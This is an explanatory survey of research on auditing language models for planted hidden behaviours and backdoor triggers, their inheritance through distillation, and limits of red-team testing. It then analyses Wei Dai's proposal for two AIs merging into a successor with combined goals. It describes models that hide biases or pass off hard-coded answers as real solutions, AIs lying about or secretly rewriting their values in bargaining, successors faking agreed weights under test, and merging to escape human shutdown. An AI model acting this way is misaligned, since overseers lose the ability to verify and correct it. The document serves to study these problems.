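Some tools made audits succeed much more often. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits using chat alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder that pointed to features about AI governance, and in 14 with activation oracles. For the model that favours Anthropic researchers, the best tool was user sampling, which has the model write the user's messages. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from other companies.

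In many other audits, the agent failed even though the tool produced good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and identify three reasons for it. One is that agents often underused good tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, they never used it. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed.

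Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and often pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, the agent found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. But it found concern for animal welfare in only 37 audits, compared with 60 without them. Steering a model towards honesty often produced false admissions of misalignment, which the agent then pursued.

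Agents also had trouble inferring the planted behaviour from the evidence. For example, one model presents hard-coded answers to impossible programming problems as complete solutions. The sparse autoencoder returned features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

A tool's ranking therefore depends partly on who built it and who uses it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested an improved version of honesty steering on the document-trained models. With this version, the agent found the behaviour 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering. A checker who had read only the first ranking would have rejected one of the best available methods.

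*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the method of Goel and colleagues, in which an adapter makes a model describe what it has learned, but with a larger model and more varied training behaviours. With this adapter, the agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits. That is six percentage points more than with the next-best tool in the paper's comparison, but only one point more than Sheshadri and colleagues report for scaffolded text completion. The adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

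The approach is much less reliable on other models. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested it on eight fine-tuned Qwen models, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% to zero, depending on the model. Where the adapter failed, more than 95% of its reports described some other behaviour, so a checker would have received a confident wrong answer. Kutsyk and Zieliński also trained a separate adapter for each model from that model's own fine-tuning data. These adapters detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. Someone who has just distilled a student normally still has the data and could train an adapter in the same way.

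### Do model organisms resemble real models?

Researchers need to check that a model shows its planted behaviour before using it to test an audit. If an auditor finds nothing in a model that barely shows its behaviour, the planting may have failed rather than the audit. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) filtered the smaller Qwen models that accompany AuditBench by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour, and used seven.

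Successfully planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose that a realistic model organism should have its planted behaviour but otherwise stay close to its base model, with the same knowledge, quality of conversation, style of reasoning and activations on ordinary text. They tested 80 published Gemma models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. These models kept 85.7% of the base model's conversation score but scored only 46.7% for natural reasoning, on a scale where 100% means a judge cannot tell their reasoning from the base model's. Retraining them with DPO repaired much of the damage.

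Wang and colleagues then built a more realistic set of models. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three biases on medical exam questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Their best models came from merging each biased model with its base in a weighted average, where q is the biased model's share. In their example, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the rate of biased answers at about three in four, and the rate fell below their threshold only when q was 0.6 or less. As q fell, medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered towards the base model's level. Merging made better model organisms, but it also showed that averaging a biased model with a clean one can make it look more normal without making it less biased.

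An AI auditor then examined 163 of these models. Its task was easier than the one in *AuditBench* because it started with ten examples of biased answers. Wang and colleagues also measured how often each model's written reasoning openly relied on the bias when it gave a biased answer. When the auditor could only chat with the models, it tended to do better on those whose reasoning did this more often (a correlation of 0.79).

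Some of the correlation may come from differences between the three biases, because race was the easiest to find and age the hardest. The correlation still suggests that a black-box audit works least well on a model that acts on a trait without mentioning it. The students in the multiple-choice opinion experiments, for example, were trained only on a letter or number for each question, so their training data contained no reasoning that could state an opinion.

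More realistic models were not consistently harder to audit. Among models with the gender bias, those that kept more of the base model's conversational quality had fewer bias-related words in their activations. Among models with the race bias, those that kept more medical accuracy had more such words. Wang and colleagues point out that these results are correlations, so the results don't show that making a model more realistic changes how visible its behaviour is.

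Distillation seems to make a behaviour harder to read. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits in small OLMo and Gemma models, such as mentioning submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods, adjusting each so that the models showed a given habit about equally often. They then distilled these models into students of the other family, again matching how often teacher and student showed the habit.

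Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in the students. They identified it 5.6% of the time in students whose teachers were trained with DPO. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the habit is easier to detect in directly trained models partly because their training text is unnatural. Students learn the habit from their teacher's ordinary answers, so they don't pick up the traces that unnatural text leaves. If so, success on most model organisms overstates how well the same tools would find an inherited trait.

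Their results also weaken the case for a remedy from the diffing research, where mixing unrelated text into the training data made a model's traces fainter. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. These models have only about a billion parameters and their habits are simple, so the results may differ for larger models with subtler behaviours.

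### How selective is an inherited trigger?

Planted behaviours also let researchers measure fidelity precisely, because they know exactly when the teacher should act. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained the meaningless string "tq". They distilled each teacher into a smaller model of the same family, using 3,000 ordinary prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

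A student that refuses whenever it sees "tq" may have copied the teacher's trigger, or it may refuse at any odd string. Sumit and colleagues therefore also tested six other two-letter strings, such as "zx" and "qv", and defined

selectivity = refusal rate on the exact trigger − mean refusal rate on the six controls

The Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at a random place in the prompt refused 96% of the time on "tq" and 51% on the controls, a selectivity of 45 points. Their students refused 16% and 19% of the time, a selectivity of −3 points.

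For comparison, the researchers also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students learned from answers written by people, except on the 150 prompts with the trigger, where they learned from the fixed refusal. The table shows refusal rates in percent and selectivity in percentage points, averaged over three teachers of each kind.

| Model family and place of trigger | Teacher: trigger / controls | Student: trigger / controls | Teacher's selectivity | Student's selectivity | Selectivity without a teacher |
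|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 96 / 51 | 16 / 19 | 45.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 |
| Llama, random | 100 / 38 | 47 / 28 | 61.2 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma, random | 100 / 14 | 79 / 26 | 85.8 | 53.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen, at the end | 100 / 99 | 95 / 44 | 0.5 | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama, at the end | 100 / 71 | 97 / 6 | 29.4 | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemma, at the end | 100 / 13 | 97 / 17 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 77.1 |

With the trigger in a random place, all nine students were less selective than their teachers, but for different reasons. In Qwen, the trigger did not carry over. Gemma's students still refused on most prompts with "tq", but they also refused on the wrong strings more often than their teachers did.

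With the trigger at the end, the Qwen and Llama students became more selective than their teachers. The Qwen teachers had learned to refuse after almost any two letters, but their students refused on fewer than half of the controls. Measuring only refusals on "tq" would have made the students look like near-perfect copies of their teachers.

The behaviour did not always come from the teacher. The Llama and Gemma reference students learned it without one, from 150 examples with the trigger at the end, almost as selectively as the distilled students did. In those cases, rejecting a suspicious teacher would not have prevented the behaviour, but removing the triggered prompts would have. When Sumit and colleagues left those prompts out, selectivity stayed within half a point of zero in every family. The teacher did matter for Gemma and Llama with a random trigger, and for Qwen with the trigger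 at the end.

Another set of Qwen students learned only from the teacher's text, without its probabilities, and reached a selectivity of 39.8 points, compared with 1.3 for students trained without a teacher. Both training sets contained the same refusals on the triggered prompts, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that another Qwen model's text is easier for a small Qwen model to learn than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few triggered examples. If that is right, the teacher made the trigger easier to learn without passing it on. Training a reference student on text from an otherwise identical teacher without the trigger would test this, because the text would have the same style.

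Test results also depend on where the trigger appears in the prompt. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of prompts refused on 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused on 10% to 14% of prompts with "tq" in the middle, but on 85% to 88% of prompts with it at the end. Someone who tested only the middle position would have concluded that distillation had nearly removed the behaviour.

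These experiments cover one string, one refusal and students of at most a billion parameters, and they include no near misses such as "TQ". Results differed for a longer trigger, an appended sentence about the regulatory climate. Qwen students refused when it was present almost as reliably as their teachers, but their refusal rate on other appended sentences rose from 45% to 56%.

### What a clean result rules out

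In practice, a checker usually doesn't know the trigger, runs many ordinary tests and hopes to see no failures. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. A model with a higher rate would fail at least once in 1,000 trials more than 95% of the time. A rate of 0.3% still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

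Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind about whether a model fails at a rate p or only half as often. The evidence in favour of the lower rate is

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

If a student model shows no bad behaviour on 520 prompts, the size of a common safety benchmark, the likelihood ratio favouring a true rate of 0.5% over 1% is about 14. The ratio favouring 0.05% over 0.1% is only about 1.3, which is almost no evidence. A test of this size can therefore give good evidence that a student lacks a common bad behaviour, but very little evidence that it lacks a rare one.

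The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If 1,000 prompts consist of 50 situations in 20 wordings each, and the model behaves identically in every wording, there are only 50 independent trials and the bound rises from 0.3% to 5.8%. The calculation also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, the bound for 1,000 independent trials rises from 0.3% to nearly 0.4%.

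Relying on clean trials also assumes that the tests resemble later use. The Llama students with the trigger at the end gave the planted refusal on about 0.1% of unmodified instructions and on 97% of those that ended in "tq". A thousand clean trials without "tq" would correctly indicate that the refusal is rare on ordinary instructions, but they wouldn't test the trigger.

For rare failures in familiar situations, a checker can do better than counting the failures seen in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a bad answer, even if no bad answer appears in the test. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, so they could forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. A forecast from prompts without a trigger would still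 miss a behaviour that depends on that trigger.

### Looking for a behaviour without its trigger

Kane and colleagues found a way to test for a suspected behaviour without knowing what sets it off. They fine-tune the model on obvious examples of the behaviour but update only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less change to show it everywhere. For a share p of the weights, they calculate

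recovered share = behaviour score after training p of the weights / score after training all of them

One test used five Qwen models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, for instance by leaving out obvious dangers. Ten attacks using prefilled replies and unusual personas produced this behaviour no more often in these models than in their clean counterparts. Training 5% of the weights made it possible to tell the misbehaving model from the clean one in all five pairs.

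The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. A recent Qwen model sometimes pretends to have run code, though other researchers needed a large search to find prompts that trigger this. With 5% of the trainable weights, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was zero for recommending hard drugs and for lashing out at the user, two behaviours that the search had not found.

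A checker could apply the same training to a student and its reference student and see which learns the teacher's trait faster. The checker has to name the trait in advance. They also have to find a suitable share of the weights to train, because training too many or too few makes the two models look alike. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

No method is guaranteed to find every planted behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that some planted behaviours in classifiers cannot be found efficiently. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a trigger cannot be protected in this way if the model learns it only from the labels on its training examples. Anyone with full access to the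 model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that sets off the behaviour, but a checker who has never seen the trigger work has no such examples.

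## Two AIs that build a successor with combined goals

Two future AIs with different goals might agree to build a successor that serves both. Each would want to know that its goals had carried over, so AIs as well as developers might need to check a child model's values. Wei Dai (2008) argued in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, that AIs could gain more by merging in this way than by trading. Nobody has tried it, so the case for and against rests on arguments and small mathematical examples.

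### The argument for merging

Dai starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, which arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the company's. Dai argues that AIs could escape agency costs too, by building a third AI that wants exactly what they agreed on. The argument needs five premises:

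1. Each AI has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and it prefers outcomes with higher numbers.
2. Both AIs can gain by cooperating, for instance by avoiding a war.
3. They can agree on how much weight the successor will give to each utility function.
4. While they build the successor, each can verify that it will try to maximise the agreed weighted average.
5. They can then transfer all their information and physical assets to it, with neither holding anything back.

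If all five hold, the AIs have to check the successor only once and never have to police each other again. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a single one.

The fourth premise matters most for checking values. Dai thinks it is much easier to verify a new AI while it is being built than to prove what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI could show harmless code while running something else. If two AIs watch their successor being built, both can see what goes into it. Dai credits Tim Freeman with a related idea, in which an AI proves what code it runs by having its replacement built while the other AI watches.

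Even if both AIs know which code the successor runs, they may not know what it will try to do. They can read its goal if it contains a short formula for the agreed average. But if it is a neural network, they could confirm every weight without learning its values, because no single weight represents a value.

Dai returned to the idea in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. If AIs can merge, they don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on such laws to protect them too. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put it at a disadvantage.

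### How the weights decide the outcome

If w is the weight on A's utility function, the successor maximises

U = w · U_A + (1 − w) · U_B

Suppose that A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and the successor can build only one factory. The utilities below are invented.

| Factory | A's utility | B's utility | Successor's utility, w = 0.61 | Successor's utility, w = 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 | 3 | 7.27 | 7.13 |
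| Staples | 2 | 15 | 7.07 | 7.33 |

A gains 8 if the successor builds the paperclip factory instead of the staple factory, and B gains 12 if it builds the staple factory. If w is the weight on A's utility and 1 − w is the weight on B's, the weighted gains are equal when 8w = 12(1 − w), or w = 0.6. The successor builds the paperclip factory above that weight and the staple factory below it. If the AIs agree on 0.61 and the successor ends up with 0.59, it builds the staple factory, and A's utility is 2 instead of 10. An error this small matters only in close decisions. If B had only 1 to gain from the staple factory, the successor would build the paperclip factory at any w above 0.11. But a powerful successor might make a few very large decisions, and one of them could be close.

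The weights also mean nothing without a common scale. If B doubles all its numbers, its preferences stay the same, but the weight at which the successor changes its choice moves from 0.6 to 0.75, so a successor with w = 0.61 now builds the staple factory. Another SL4 message, *UCaRtMaAI paper*, avoids this problem by having the AI rate every situation from 0 to 1,023 for each person it serves. A shared range makes the arithmetic possible, but it assumes that the difference between the best and worst situations matters equally to everyone, and the two AIs would have to bargain over that assumption too.

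A weight also differs from a share of the resources. *Values handshakes* quotes a passage by Scott Alexander in which a paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war against a thumbtack AI. Instead of fighting, they build a successor that converts the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 do not generally produce that mix. The table shows how much the successor would spend on paperclips if both products cost the same and both AIs had the same kind of utility function.

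| Utility from an amount x | Share spent on paperclips |
|---|---|
| x | 100% |
| √x | 69% |
| log x | 60% |

Averaging two goals does not usually divide the results in the proportions used for the average, just as averaging two models' weights does not average their behaviour. An observer who saw that 69% of the output was paperclips might wrongly conclude that the thumbtack AI had been cheated.

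### When rational AIs would refuse to merge

Within two months, Dai found a problem with the proposal. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, another gets 1 if at least 60% becomes staples, and each gets 0 otherwise. Suppose a successor could reach the paperclip goal with 99% probability or the staple goal with 98%. If it weights the two goals equally, it will always pursue paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it refuses to merge.

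A coin toss between the goals would give each AI a chance of nearly 50%, which both might accept. But an agent that maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted average utility) cannot prefer the toss, because the toss has an expected utility halfway between 0.99 and 0.98, which is less than 0.99. The AIs could instead toss the coin themselves and build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. The loser would then want to back out, so both would have to give up their assets before the toss.

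Differences in belief cause similar trouble. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt to open it costs a dollar. The contents are worth 3 to each AI, and the dollar is worth 2 if spent elsewhere. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each combination a probability of 45%. It expects only 1.35 from an attempt, which is less than 2, so it would leave the safe alone, and both AIs would therefore rather stay separate.

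Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what a successor should do when its makers' beliefs differ. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. Critch and Russell prove that no robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's values can carry it out.

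The solution is to let the weights change as evidence comes in. Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each. When the cake turns out to be red, the robot multiplies Alice's and Bob's weights by the probabilities they each gave to red, which gives 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Alice everything is now worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to the robot, compared with 20 for an even split.

Two AIs can therefore still build a successor with combined goals, but their agreement has to specify a rule for changing the weights on those goals. This makes checking harder, because a robot that gives Alice the whole cake could be following the agreement or could have favoured her from the start, and a checker can't tell which from that decision alone.

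### AIs without an explicit utility function

The main objection to Dai's proposal is that AIs may have no utility functions to average. Today's language models do not contain a utility function as a separate component, and whatever goals they have are spread through a neural network. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a language model's many values cannot be reduced to a single utility function, because the model adapts to each prompt and can give answers that imply inconsistent values.

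*Utility Engineering* (2025) gives some reason to doubt this. It analyses models' values as utility functions and concludes that values emerge "in a meaningful sense". But Zhou and Ackerman's ranking predicted models' choices without predicting how well the models worked for each outcome, so a utility function fitted to choices may leave out much of what drives behaviour. The function would also have to be very accurate to settle a close decision like the one between the two factories. A fitted function reasonably summarises a model's preferences, but another AI would not yet stake all its assets on it.

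One of Dai's replies is that AIs without utility functions could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. This is possible, but it gives up the main advantage of the original proposal. Without a formula for the compromise, the AIs would have nothing exact to verify and would have to rely on the kinds of behavioural tests and comparisons of internals that researchers use on models today.

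Another reply is that AIs may come to represent their values explicitly as they improve themselves, because this would protect those values from manipulation and accidental changes and make cooperation easier. Dai also suggests that they might not need a formula if they could isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values. The successor could then maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs, which avoids the problems of averaging the network weights. AIs that could isolate their values could merge and might outcompete AIs that couldn't.

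These replies are predictions about AIs that don't exist yet. The competitive argument also holds only if the benefits of merging outweigh whatever an AI loses by making its values separable. Dai sees a danger here because simple goals, such as making paperclips, would be the easiest for AIs to state and merge.

### Misstated and altered values

Even an AI with an explicit utility function has a reason to lie about it. In the factory example with w = 0.61, B only has to claim that it values the staple factory at 16 instead of the true 15. The successor then values the staple factory at 7.46 and the paperclip factory at 7.27, so it chooses the staple factory, as B wanted.

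Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarises results for the Nash bargaining rule, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. A party does better under this rule when its opponent's utility function is more concave, meaning that extra units lose value faster. Each party therefore gains by making its own function look less concave than it is.

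Suppose that A and B both value an amount x of some resource at √x. If both are honest, each gets half. If A claims to value it at x while B stays honest, the rule gives A the share x that maximises x · √(1 − x), which is two thirds. If B tells the same lie, each gets half again. Lies don't always cancel out. Kıbrıs notes that when parties can also hide which goods they prefer, there may be another outcome that both would prefer, although some equilibria are still efficient.

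Inspecting an AI's code would expose a simple lie, but not a change of values made before the inspection. An AI could claim that it would suffer terribly without a larger share, then rewrite itself to make the claim true, and an inspection of its current utility function would confirm it. The other AI therefore needs to know where the value came from, and in particular whether the AI had it before the bargaining began.

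Dai accepts that the merger can't rely on reported utility functions, or even on correctly observed current ones. The AIs would have to work out each other's original values, perhaps from records of how each was trained. Dai thinks a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess. But an equally intelligent opponent could put as much effort into deceiving it, and records of the opponent's earlier behaviour may not show whether its values changed sincerely or it got better at hiding them. AIs might instead learn to reveal their internals verifiably, on condition that the other side does the same, but how they would do this is unknown. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI agents negotiate by making commitments based on their values. It lists as an open research question how to protect against agents that falsely claim such commitments.

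### What the two AIs would have to prove

In the experiments on distillation and merging, one research team usually controls the whole comparison. It knows what it did to the parents, can train a reference student, and can repeat the experiment if the result is unclear. The two AIs would have none of these advantages unless they could agree on how to run the comparison. Neither could trust the other's test questions or reference model, and neither parent would remain after the transfer to correct a mistake.

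They would also need far more precision than researchers usually do. A researcher can learn a lot from finding that a student inherited roughly three quarters of its teacher's trait, but A lost its factory because one weight was off by 0.02. If the parents' utility functions are known and the successor answers honestly, testing can reach this precision. The AIs could ask the successor about a choice where its answer would change at w = 0.5, then one where it would change at 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the first answer, and keep halving the range. Seven answers would narrow w to a range of less than 0.01.

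A dishonest successor could pass this test by answering with the agreed weights and using others later. Either AI might try to build in such behaviour, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some behaviours planted in classifiers cannot be found efficiently. The AIs would therefore need a proof about the successor itself that each could check with its own tools. It would have to cover the weights, the scales and the rule for changing the weights, and show that nothing could override them. No current method can provide such a proof for the values of a large neural network.

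A trusted third party could do the checking for both. Dai suggests this for minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves to share a combined utility function. This stops working when only two such groups are left, because nobody else can act as the third party.
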